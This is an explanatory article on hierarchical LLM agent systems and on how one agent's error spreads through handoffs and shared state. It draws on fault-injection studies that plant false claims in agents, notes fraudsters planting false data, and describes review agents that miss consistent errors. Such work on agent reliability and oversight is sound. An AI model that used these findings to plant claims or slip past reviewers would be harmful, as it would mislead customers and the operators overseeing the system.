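# Hierarchical supervisor and gatekeeper architectures for LLM agents: how handoffs and shared state contain or spread one model's error

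## What are gatekeepers, supervisors and workers, and what does it mean to contain an error?

A hierarchical multi-agent system is a program in which several AI agents share a task and at least one directs the others. The agents run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Builders use these systems for customer service, programming and research, among other things. Each agent works largely from the other agents' output, so it can build on another agent's mistake. How far the mistake spreads depends a good deal on how the agents are connected and what information passes between them.

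### From a language model to an agent

On its own, a language model only writes text. Developers let it act by giving it tools, which are functions the model can request by name. In a tool call, the model writes a short structured request, and ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. For example, to find out when a customer bought something, the model might request a lookup function and supply an order number. An LLM agent is a model that works this way in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it stops. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, describes an agent as little more than this loop. It distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance, although many systems combine the two.

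An agent's only view of its task is its context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once, including instructions, conversation, tool results and the model's own earlier notes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, every file the agent opens and every idea it abandons stays in the window, which slows the agent down and raises the cost, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026). Giving a side task to a second agent with its own window keeps this clutter out of the first agent's window, since the second agent may read forty files and return only a paragraph.

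Context is probably the main reason builders split work, but there are others. *Multi-agent*, a documentation page from LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, mentions agents that have too many tools and choose badly among them, separate teams that want to maintain separate agents, and tasks whose parts can run at the same time.

Dividing work among several agents uses more tokens (words or pieces of words). The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which an agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. LangChain acknowledges that a single agent with the right tools and instructions can often do about as well. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* tells developers to start with one agent whenever they can. In October 2026 Anthropic published advice on folding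 subagents back into the main agent, saying that using fewer can improve quality as well as cost and speed.

### Who may decide what

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to ask for a refund. The gatekeeper is the agent that reads the message first. It may answer the customer, refuse the request, ask for more detail, such as a missing order number, or route the message onward. Here it classifies the message as a refund request and routes it, but does not decide whether the customer gets a refund.

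The message goes to a supervisor, also called an orchestrator or manager. The supervisor splits the task, assigns each part to an agent, reads the results and decides what happens next. It has three workers, or subagents, below it. The billing worker looks up orders and makes payments, the policy worker applies the shop's refund rules, and the notification worker writes to the customer. A worker decides how to do its own part, but not what the other parts are or whether the plan makes sense.

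Instructions alone don't reliably keep an agent in its role. In a 2025 tutorial, LangChain gave a research worker a web search tool and told it, in capitals, to do no maths. In one printed run the worker returned a percentage anyway, though it may have found the figure rather than calculated it. Restricting an agent's tools limits it more firmly. For example, a notification worker without a payment function cannot pay anyone, even if it concludes that it should.

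A gatekeeper and a supervisor both send work to other agents, but only the supervisor gets control back. After a gatekeeper routes a request, the receiving agent carries on from there, often talking to the customer directly. OpenAI frames the choice for developers as which agent owns the final answer. The difference in code can be small. In LangChain's tutorial, each worker has a connection back to the supervisor, and deleting those connections turns the supervisor into a router. A supervisor also usually keeps track of the conversation over many turns, while a router, according to LangChain's current documentation, typically makes a single classification and keeps no running record.

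For a simple request to buy coffee, LangChain counts three model calls with a router and four with a supervisor, because the worker's result has to go back through the main agent. This extra step means that an agent with a view of the whole task reads the result before anything else happens, whereas with pure routing the customer may be the first to see it.

Docker's *Multi-Agent* and OpenAI both use "handoff" only when one agent passes control to another, and use other words when a supervisor delegates part of a task and gets the result back. In a broader sense that is more useful for following errors, a handoff is any transfer of a task or of control from one agent to another, along with any information sent with it.

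### Who can send to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of connections among its agents. In the simplest topology, independent agents work in parallel without exchanging anything, and ordinary code gathers their answers at the end. Each agent may do a different part of the job, or all may do the same job and take a vote.

In a chain, each agent works on the output of the agent before it. If the refund system were a chain, the billing worker would pass the purchase date to the policy worker, which would pass a verdict to the notification worker, and no agent would go back to check earlier work. Anthropic suggests putting programmed checks, or gates, between the steps of a chain. In a star, one agent is the hub, and all the others communicate only with it. The refund system is a star, with the supervisor as its hub and the gatekeeper and three workers around it. In a mesh, any agent can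 send messages to any other and decide which agent goes next.

With *n* agents, a chain or a star has *n* − 1 links and a full mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so the five agents of the refund system would have four links in a chain or star and ten in a full mesh. Having fewer links does not by itself contain errors, since everything in a star passes through one agent.

Large systems often stack stars on top of each other. A big shop might have one supervisor for refunds, another for deliveries, and a third that directs those two. According to LangChain's 2025 documentation, the reason is that a single supervisor starts to choose badly among agents or loses track of the context as the number of agents grows. These are the same problems that led people to split up the work in the first place.

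A topology diagram can mislead because agents also share information by reading the same record. In the 2025 tutorial, the supervisor and its two workers form a star, with no line between the workers. But each handoff passed along the full message history, including the workers' intermediate steps, so the maths worker could read everything the research worker had written. In how it could spread a mistake, the system was therefore closer to a mesh. LangChain no longer actively maintains the package behind the tutorial's ready-made supervisor. In the design LangChain now recommends, a subagent starts with a clean context unless the developer chooses to pass in the history.

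### Two older ideas

The shared record goes back to a speech-recognition program of the 1970s. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a set of independent programs called knowledge sources, each handling one kind of expertise, such as syllables, words or grammar. They communicated only through a common database, the blackboard, where any of them could write a hypothesis or change an existing one. The blackboard could hold competing hypotheses for the same stretch of sound, such as "tell Bob rings" and "till Bob brings". One knowledge source did nothing but rate the credibility of each new or changed hypothesis. A scheduler ran whichever waiting action it estimated would help most. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, Hearsay-II interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly. Its designers assumed that the knowledge sources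 would make mistakes, and a wrong entry did little harm as long as better-supported entries outranked it.

The idea of a supervisor comes from software for telephone exchanges. Joe Armstrong and colleagues at the Swedish company Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for large telecom programs, which they assumed would always contain bugs. Armstrong's *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003) argued that when components share resources, an error in one can damage another, so Erlang keeps its processes apart and lets them interact only by messages. A worker process does the job, and a supervisor process watches it and steps in when it fails, for instance by restarting it. Supervisors can also watch other supervisors, which produces a supervision tree. Today's agent frameworks offer versions of both the supervisor and Hearsay-II's shared store.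 An LLM supervisor assigns work and watches over it, but it has to read the worker's answers, whereas an Erlang supervisor reacted to a worker's failure and did not judge its answers. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) also describes a "shared state" pattern, in which agents read and write a common store with no coordinator and act on whatever they find there, with no counterpart to Hearsay-II's ratings.

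### One misread date

Suppose the refund request arrives on 20 September 2026, and the shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. The order record shows the purchase date as 09/04/2026, with the day first, so the customer bought the item on 9 April, 164 days earlier, and is not eligible for a refund. The billing worker reads the month first and reports 4 September, 16 days before the request.

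Several things can happen to such an error, and people tend to confuse them. The table traces the wrong date through the system's five agents.

| Outcome | What happens | Agents relying on the wrong date | Actions relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The database spells out the month, and the billing worker reads 9 April | 0 of 5 | None |
| Contained | The policy worker compares the report with the order record, finds a conflict and stops the case | 1 of 5 | None |
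| Corrected late | The system pays; a week later an employee restores the right date and asks for the money back | 4 of 5, until the correction | Payment, email |
| Adopted by all | Nobody notices; the customer writes again, and the gatekeeper reads the case record and confirms the refund | 5 of 5 | Payment, email, confirmation |

The last two columns show the error's reach, which is the share of agents, outputs and actions that come to depend on it. Containment means keeping that share small, and it does not require anyone to know the right answer. In the contained case, the billing worker's report is still wrong when the policy worker stops the process, and a person may need an hour to work out which date is true. An error can also be corrected after containment has failed, as happens a week after the payment. Armstrong's (2014) lecture slides, *Fault Tolerance 101*, likewise list detecting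 errors, correcting them and stopping their spread as separate tasks.

An agent counts towards an error's reach only if it adopts the false claim, that is, uses it as a premise for its own output. In the contained case, the supervisor passed on the date "4 September" when it forwarded the billing worker's report to the policy worker, but it had not yet based anything on that date. If it had ordered the payment because of the date, it would have adopted the error.

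An error that reaches few agents can still do more damage than one that reaches many. If an error affects only one agent in five but that agent can make payments, the shop may lose more money than it would from a mistake that all five repeat in an internal note. The contained case also depends on the policy worker reading 09/04/2026 correctly, and if both workers run on the same model, they may well misread it in the same way.

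### Errors that do not crash

If the billing worker's database lookup had failed outright, the surrounding software would have detected the failure and could have retried the lookup or restarted the worker, using old and well-understood methods. Armstrong observed that the system running a program cannot tell what counts as an error. Its only sign of trouble is an exception, the signal a program raises when it cannot continue. The misread date, "4 September 2026", raises no exception because it has the right format and lies in the past, and the policy worker's arithmetic on it will be correct.

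LangChain's tutorial contains a small example of this. Two versions of the system calculate what share of US economic output in 2024 came from New York State. In one run, the answer is 7.87 percent, based on a US total of $29.18 trillion. In the other, the research worker supplies a projected total of $28.18 trillion and a lower figure for New York, and the maths worker gets 7.67 percent. Both divisions are correct and neither run crashed, but the maths worker had no way to tell which inputs to trust. The gap hardly matters here, but a bad number would pass through the system in the same way.

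Programmers can deliberately make a program crash on some wrong content. Armstrong advised writing requirements as checks that run with the program and raise an exception when they fail. A check that the purchase date matches the date on the card payment would catch the billing worker's mistake, but a check that the date is not in the future would miss it. Such checks therefore depend on someone guessing correctly what might go wrong, and for much of what language models write (a summary of a complaint, a judgement about tone) it is hard to say what to check.

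The billing worker misread the date by accident, but someone could also plant the same false date on purpose. A fraudster might do it to get the refund, and a researcher might do it to see how far the error spreads. Researchers call such deliberate tests fault injection, and much of the evidence on containment comes from them. Agents downstream may be unable to tell a planted date from a misread one. But an attacker can choose which agent to deceive, and will presumably pick one that the others rely on, while accidental errors occur wherever a model happens to make them. A fault-injection experiment can therefore show how far an error spreads once it is inside a system, but not how often errors arise there in normal use.

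## How does one agent's mistake spread to the others?

In the refund system, the billing worker's wrong date passes to the other agents as ordinary text. The worker reports "purchased 4 September", and the software adds the report to the supervisor's context window. The supervisor forwards the report to the policy worker, which counts 16 days and concludes that the customer is eligible. The notification worker then drafts an email confirming a refund for the purchase of 4 September. The supervisor now has three consistent messages in its context, and nothing in them shows that they all depend on the billing worker's reading of a single field.

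### From a message to a premise

To spread, an error has to enter another agent's context, and that agent has to adopt it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if removing the claim from its context would invalidate its conclusion. The second condition matters because the policy worker's verdict may be the single word "eligible", and searching that message for "4 September" would not reveal the error.

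Each agent that adopts a mistaken claim becomes another apparent source for it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) describes agents that take repeated exposure to a claim as evidence for it, so their confidence rises even though no one has checked it.

An error can change form as it passes between agents, which makes it harder to spot. In an example from *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent computes an 8.3 percent rise from the wrong figure, a writer agent turns the rise into a sentence about supply chains, and a reviewer agent with no source documents approves the reasoning. Singh and Pawar tested this four-agent pipeline by planting 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output and having GPT-4o look for suspicious claims at every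 stage, also without the source documents. GPT-4o caught 72.0 percent of the planted errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9 percent in the reviewer's. Part of that drop may come from figures that the writer left out.

Errors that nobody planted seem to spread in a similar way. In 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and the first visible symptom. Most commonly, a false belief formed in the task record, passed to another agent, and then led to an action. Among the runs from Who&When, a collection of failure logs from multi-agent systems, invented facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps. Misread observations, the kind of mistake the billing worker made with the date, surfaced after a median of 8.5 steps, though there were only ten of them.

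### Treating the error as an infection

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim with equations borrowed from the study of epidemics. The model follows a single claim through a system of *n* agents in rounds, and uses five quantities:

- *A*, the adjacency matrix, is a table of ones and zeros. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads the output of agent *j*, and 0 if it does not.
- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*.
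- β (beta) is the transmission probability, the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it to one particular reader in one round.
- δ (delta) is the decay rate, the chance per round that an agent drops the claim, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.
- *S*(*t*) is the coverage, the average of *s*ᵢ(*t*) over all agents.

The probability for each agent changes from one round to the next by this rule:

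*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that does not hold it yet. For each agent *j* that the agent reads, β*s*ⱼ(*t*) is the chance that *j* holds the claim and passes it on, so 1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*) is the chance that this does not happen. The product (∏) of these values is the chance that none of the sources passes the claim on, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one does.

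Suppose a hub exchanges messages with each of four workers, with β = 0.67 and δ = 0. If the error starts at the hub, the hub is each worker's only source and certainly holds the error, so each worker has a 0.67 probability of holding it after one round. A worker that doesn't adopt it in the first round faces the same risk in the second, so the probability rises to 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.89.

If the error starts at one worker instead, it can reach the other workers only through the hub. After one round, the hub is at 0.67 and the other three workers are still at zero. After two rounds, each of those three is at 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45.

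| Round | Error starts at the hub: each worker | Coverage | Error starts at a worker: hub | Each other worker | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 74% | 0.67 | 0 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 91% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 97% | 0.99 | 0.78 | 86% |

The last row slightly overstates the spread from a worker. It gives 0.78 for the other workers, but working through all the possible cases gives 0.75. The difference arises because the rule uses average probabilities and ignores that a hub free of the claim in round 2 was also free of it in round 1.

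With δ = 0, no agent drops the claim, so both runs approach 100 percent infection, and starting at a worker only delays the spread by about a round. But in two real star-shaped frameworks, Xie and colleagues measured infection rates of 16 percent or less when the error started at a worker. A hub may well be less likely to adopt a worker's claim than workers are to adopt the hub's, but the model uses the same β in both directions.

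### When does a small error grow?

Xie and colleagues also derive a shortcut for telling whether an error will grow at first. While all the probabilities are small, 1 − *s*ᵢ is close to 1 and the product is close to a plain sum. For example, with β = 0.5 and two sources at 0.1 each, the full formula gives 0.0975 and the sum gives 0.1. The rule then becomes

***s***(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] ***s***(*t*)

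where ***s*** is the list of all the agents' probabilities and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The shortcut fails for large probabilities. In the example with the error at the hub, it would put each worker at 1.34 after two rounds.

Multiplying the list by *A* adds up, for each agent, the probabilities of the agents it reads. In a network with feedback, repeated multiplication eventually scales the numbers by a steady factor, the spectral radius ρ(*A*), which is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), which is more than 1 exactly when βρ(*A*) > δ.

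With five agents, the spectral radius ρ(*A*) is 2 for the two-way star and 4 for the full mesh. In the star, if the hub has the value *x* and each worker has the value *y*, multiplying by *A* gives the hub 4*y* and each worker *x*. If both grow by the same factor *r*, then *rx* = 4*y* and *ry* = *x*, so *r*² = 4 and *r* = 2. In the mesh, every agent reads the four others, so if all start with the same value, one multiplication makes it four times as large.

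In a one-way chain, the first agent reads no other agent's output, so multiplying by *A* once makes its value zero. The second multiplication makes the second agent's value zero, and after five the whole list is zero. The spectral radius ρ(*A*) is therefore 0, so βρ(*A*) cannot exceed δ for any β.

Yet errors plainly travel down chains. The chain in *From Spark to Fire* really is one-way, with links running only from each agent to the next, and the paper's own measurements contradict the criterion:

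| Topology (five agents) | ρ(*A*) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(*A*) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |

The spectral radius measures whether an error can sustain itself by looping back to agents upstream, but an error can spread down a chain without any loop. With β = 0.92, an error at the first agent has a 0.92⁴ = 72 percent chance of reaching the fifth without delay, and in the model each agent that holds the claim tries to pass it on again every round. For the refund system, ρ(*A*) does not show whether the wrong date will reach the payment before the run ends, which is the practical question. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) in effect excludes chains from its own version of the threshold,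 because it requires every agent to be able to influence every other, directly or indirectly.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid the problem by following a run only as far as it goes. They treat each call to an agent as a separate point in a diagram, so a supervisor that acts three times appears three times. The diagram of any finite run therefore has no loops, even if the agents form a star or a mesh. If *W* is the matrix of link strengths in that diagram, then *W*² describes influence that travels over two links, *W*³ over three, and so on. Summing these powers up to the length of the longest path gives the total effect of an error. For the five-agent chain, the sum stops at *W*⁴, which contains the 72 percent.

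### How good are the fitted numbers?

The values of β and δ in the table come from a small test. Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times per topology, and planted a random, meaningless codeword. They counted an agent as infected once its output contained the exact codeword. This makes infection easy to detect, but it measures whether agents copy text, not whether they accept a claim as true.

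The model's curves match the observed ones closely, typically to within about 3 percentage points for the star and the chain. But each fit adjusts two numbers to match only four later points on a curve, so a close match is not very strong evidence. The fit also starts every agent at the average level observed in the first round, so it doesn't account for where the error began. The first agent in a chain reads no other agent's output, so its modelled probability can never rise above that starting average, even if it was the agent that received the codeword.

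Another comparison casts doubt on the criterion. Xie and colleagues built a second chain in which each neighbouring pair had a 30 percent chance of a return link. A single return link raises ρ(*A*) from 0 to 1, but coverage in this chain ended lower, at 82.3 percent.

The model also fits real tasks with planted false claims, though less well. Its predictions are typically off by about 17 percentage points, and the fitted β varies across frameworks from 0.22 for CrewAI to 0.985 for LangChain. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, but LangGraph's β is about twice as high, so β evidently depends on more than the topology. The fitted δ never exceeds 0.02 in these tasks. With so little decay, almost any system with a loop satisfies βρ(*A*) > δ, so the criterion hardly separates safe designs from risky ones. In LangGraph, it still indicated growth after the paper's screening layer had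 cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, even though coverage ended at only 18 percent. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested the spread of errors more directly in six widely used frameworks. They planted one false claim in a single agent's instructions and tracked how many agents had accepted it after each message. They did not count agents that mentioned the claim only to reject it.

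| Framework | Topology | Agents | Shape of the coverage curve | Average final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | Rises in steps | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | Rises in steps | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | Jumps once the hub adopts | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | Jumps once the hub adopts | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | Near-complete within three messages | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | Near-complete within three messages | 100% |

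In five of the frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. LangChain's results varied more, so in some runs at least one agent did not adopt it. In the meshes, it takes about three messages for each of the three agents to have a turn.

The frameworks' reviewing and quality-assurance agents did not reliably stop the claim. AutoGen's reviewer read the entire conversation, LangChain's came last and saw what earlier agents had produced, and CrewAI's reported to the manager without reading the other workers' messages directly. But all of them worked from material that other agents had written, so a reviewer looking for contradictions will find none if the claim is consistent throughout that material.

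These figures probably overstate how easily an everyday mistake would spread. An agent has good reason to trust its own instructions, so the first agent was almost certain to adopt the claim. Each system also had only three or four agents, so only two or three more had to adopt the claim for it to reach all of them.

### Many errors instead of one

A model of one claim can't show what happens to the overall quality of a text, and there the evidence looks more favourable. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an improved version. They planted nothing in these runs and scored the errors that the models made on their own. Their model for the error score *h* of the *i*-th agent is

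*h*ᵢ = α*h*ᵢ₋₁ + (a term for the difficulty of the question) + noise

If α is between −1 and 1, inherited errors fade and the score settles at the question term divided by 1 − α. A hard question therefore leaves some errors however long the chain is.

In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues tracked from one agent to the next, 35.2 percent were errors that were corrected, 21.3 percent were errors that persisted, and 7.3 percent were errors that got worse. Another 11.4 percent disappeared, which lowers the error score but can also remove true statements.

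The models' average scores show that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains and Llama 3 always wrote third, so the choice of models may explain some of the improvement. It does not seem to explain all of it, because when Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 still finished at about 0.33, below the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it wrote first.

A falling average is compatible with the spread that Xie and colleagues measured, because a team of agents can fix most of its errors and still pass on one plausible false claim. For the refund customer, the only claim that matters is the purchase date. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* also had a better chance of correcting errors, because each went back to the original question and could answer it from its own knowledge. A policy worker can't check a kettle's purchase date that way.

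### Are repeated exposures independent?

The fitted values suggest that an agent's sources are not separate chances of infection, although the product in Xie and colleagues' rule treats them that way. In the chain, where an agent has one source, β is 0.92. In the mesh, β is 0.37, so an agent whose four sources all hold the codeword has a 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84 percent chance of picking it up, which is no higher than the chance from one source in the chain.

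Jamshidi's model replaces the constant β with a probability of adoption that rises with how confident the source sounds, falls with how much the two agents disagree, and also depends on how the source is connected. Jamshidi ran six agents for five rounds on 1,317 questions and, for runs in which an attacker interfered, calculated a reproduction number, the average number of further adoptions that each false claim causes. A claim should keep spreading if this number is above 1.

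| Topology (six agents) | Reproduction number | Average number of agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Full mesh | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| Scale-free (a few agents hold most of the links) | 1.21 | 5.6 |

The scale-free network, the closest of the three to a hierarchy, did worst even though a full mesh has more links. The ring is below the threshold, but the claim still reached two agents on average, which could be enough to approve a refund. Without an attacker, hallucinations fell slightly over the five rounds, to 94% of their initial level. Both studies of ordinary errors found that discussion reduces them on average, whereas deliberately planted claims tend to spread.

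### Does transmission stay constant?

Using a single β also means treating every handoff as equally likely to pass the error on. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, the planted figure was present in 96.8 percent of cases after the researcher, 92.2 percent after the analyst, 65.9 percent after the writer and 60.7 percent after the reviewer. It therefore survived the three handoffs at rates of 95, 71 and 92 percent. The largest drop was at the writer, which had to condense the material into 300 to 500 words.

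Singh and Pawar model an error as it passes from raw fact to calculation to narrative to approved text. They estimate that a check against the source figures misses 24.6 percent of errors at the first handoff, 48.3 percent at the second and 89.3 percent at the third. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10.6 percent of errors survive all three checks, but they measured 16.2 percent in the final reports. They attribute the gap to numbers that agents had rounded or rewritten in other units. The multiplication also assumes that an error missed once is no harder to catch the next time, which seems unlikely for a rounded or converted number.

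Niu and colleagues model receiving a claim separately from acting on it. An agent may be susceptible, exposed (it has received the claim but not used it), infectious (it uses the claim or passes it on) or corrected. A corrected agent can become susceptible again. With these states, a designer can distinguish between checks that stop an agent from adopting a claim and checks that shorten the time it spends repeating it.

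In their model, the effect of adding links depends on whether each reader gets the full message. If every reader does, more links mean more exposures, and the reproduction number rises with ρ(*A*). If a sender instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, each link gets weaker as links are added, and the threshold no longer depends on the topology. Most LLM systems are probably closer to the first case, since a supervisor that sends a report to five workers gives each of them the whole text.

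To test the first case, Niu and colleagues connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 in networks where each agent had two, four or five neighbours. A false answer planted at one agent spread directly to an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours, respectively. One third of exposed neighbours adopted it in every network, so the extra spread came entirely from extra exposures. The design largely guaranteed this result, because each agent saw reliability ratings for its own source and for the incoming claim and always chose the higher-rated one, so exactly two of the six agents could be persuaded. The experiment is therefore better evidence that errors spread further when more agents are exposed than it is of how LLMs form beliefs.

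Links also carry correct information, so cutting them can make agents less accurate. In one of Niu and colleagues' calculations, 32 agents are each right 65 percent of the time on their own and take a majority vote with their neighbours. Each agent needs 16 neighbours for that vote to be right 90 percent of the time. Some networks with that many links still keep errors from multiplying if exposed agents adopt false claims fairly rarely, but no such network does if agents adopt them often enough. The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently of one another, which is often untrue of agents running on the same model.

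Yu and colleagues tested most directly whether one number can describe the spread. They planted errors in six kinds of workflow on three Qwen models and compared ways of predicting how strongly the final answer would react. A single multiplier from the planted error to the final answer predicted this poorly, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.27 (a perfect ranking would score 1). Their own method separately measures how an error changes each agent's input and how the agent responds, then combines the results along the path of the run. Its rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.85. The method predicted the size of the effect less well, missing by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the single multiplier. A developer could use such measurements to identify which workflows are most exposed to an error, but not to forecast how much damage it would do.

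## What does a gatekeeper do, and what happens when it misjudges a request?

A gatekeeper's mistake occurs before any other agent receives the request, whereas the billing worker's misread date enters the refund case partway through. The other agents often receive only the gatekeeper's label and the text it passed on, so they start from its mistake.

### From first message to handoff

The gatekeeper first checks whether the system should process a message at all, since it might be abusive or contain text meant to override the agents' instructions. It then identifies what the customer wants done, such as a refund rather than a repair. It must do both before it can decide whether to answer the request itself, refuse it, ask for missing information or route it, and to which worker. It can also escalate the case to a person.

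Agents can make fairly basic mistakes when they pass on a request. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes tests of agents with separate office roles in which some agents never called the specialist they needed, left out information the specialist needed, or delegated the steps in the wrong order.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that the British bank NatWest has built for customers who report fraud, scams and disputed payments. An LLM agent questions the customer over several turns, then classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive so that it reaches the right specialist team. The agent's instructions contain the bank's policies, an order for the questions and a list of prohibitions. Separate filters check incoming messages and outgoing replies. Another agent looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable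 or wants to end the chat, and offers those customers another route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team.

In the published tests, LLMs played the customers in about 3,000 cases, using transcripts of old phone calls and the bank's case records, and the bank's own experts chatted with the agent over three rounds. No live customers took part. Classification accuracy was 20.0 to 30.6 percent better than with the old phone menu for the simulated customers, depending on the model, and 16.0 percent better for the experts. Atreya and colleagues report only these gains, not the accuracy itself, so it is unclear how many customers would still reach the wrong team.

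More than 90 percent of the agent's handoffs out of the chat were warranted (precision), and more than 90 percent of warranted handoffs happened (recall). At that recall, the agent could still miss nearly one in ten customers who should have been handed off. The test also relied on set trigger phrases, which a distressed person may not use. The input filters detected manipulation attempts and hate speech with over 98 percent accuracy, and the output filters detected invented content with over 95 percent accuracy.

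### Rules, a trained classifier or an LLM?

A gatekeeper can use fixed rules, such as sending any message that contains "refund" to billing. It can use a classifier trained on past requests that people have labelled. Or it can give an LLM the message and a description of each agent, and have the LLM choose an agent.

Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) compared rules with an LLM in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, using 351 requests to an IBM software-monitoring system. The system applies keyword rules first and uses the LLM only if no rule matches. The rules looked accurate because 289 of the requests were to match up the fields of two databases, and nearly all of those began with "map". But many requests for a database query began with "Show me", and the rules sent these to the chart-drawing agent or to no agent. The LLM routed most of them correctly when it was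 used, but in the combined system a rule had often already fired.

Overall accuracy hid the problem, because a router that always chose the most common task would have been right 82 percent of the time. But its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and counts every agent equally, would have been 0.23. The LLM on its own scored 0.83.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test with 26 tasks, ten of which had missing or misleading surface labels. Rules based on the labels routed all 16 ordinary tasks correctly and none of the other ten, while an LLM routed all 26 correctly. A simple program that compared the words of each task description with a typical description for each route got 24 right, including all ten with bad labels. Whether the router reads the request itself seems to matter most here. Chen and colleagues designed the ten tasks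 so that the labels wouldn't help, so the rules' score of zero on them doesn't show how often such rules fail in practice.

Trained classifiers can also beat LLMs. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) used a public collection of 47,837 support tickets in eight categories. A small language model trained on 33,486 of them classified 87.9 percent of 1,000 test tickets correctly, compared with 47.7 percent for the best prompted LLM. But the LLMs were small and saw only the category names and at most 24 examples. Few people could correctly apply categories such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" with so little information. The gap probably reflects the value of knowing how an organisation sorts its requests more than the limits of LLMs.

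*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) includes a demonstration of a triage agent for security alerts. Fixed rules had a recall of 0.75 and an LLM had a recall of 1.00, with no false alarms from either. This comparison deserves very little weight because it used only six alerts, all synthetic. With so few alerts, a recall of 0.75 must mean three out of four, so the difference is a single alert.

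Rules are still useful where certain words nearly always call for the same response. *KumbhDoot* (2026), a design for a public-service assistant at mass gatherings, first checks each query against a list of emergency phrases and sends any match down a fixed path. It compares every other query with about 520 examples in English, Hindi and Marathi, assigns it the intent of the closest example, and records how similar the two are.

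### How sure should it be?

That recorded score can serve as a measure of confidence, and a threshold on it tells the gatekeeper when to stop deciding for itself. Let *p* be the probability that the chosen route is right, *c*ᵥ the cost of a wrong route, and *c*ₕ the cost of having a person decide. Routing automatically has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*ᵥ, so it is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*c*ᵥ ≤ *c*ₕ, which means

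*p* ≥ 1 − *c*ₕ/*c*ᵥ

The threshold is 0.80 if a wrong route costs five times as much as a person's decision, and 0.95 if it costs twenty times as much.

Gupta applied the five-to-one ratio to a simple word-based classifier. Scaled to 1,000 tickets, the results were:

| | Route every ticket | Route only if the score is at least 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Routed correctly | 847 | 670 |
| Routed wrongly | 153 | 35 |
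| Sent to a person | 0 | 295 |
| Total cost (one person's decision = 1) | 763 | 472 |

The threshold prevents 118 wrong routes, but it also sends people 177 tickets that the classifier would have routed correctly. Gupta chose 0.60 because it gave the lowest cost on a separate set of tickets. It differs from 0.80 because the classifier's score is not a true probability. Gupta's figures imply that the classifier was right on about 85 percent of tickets scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 and about 73 percent of those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, so the actual break-even score is close to 0.60.

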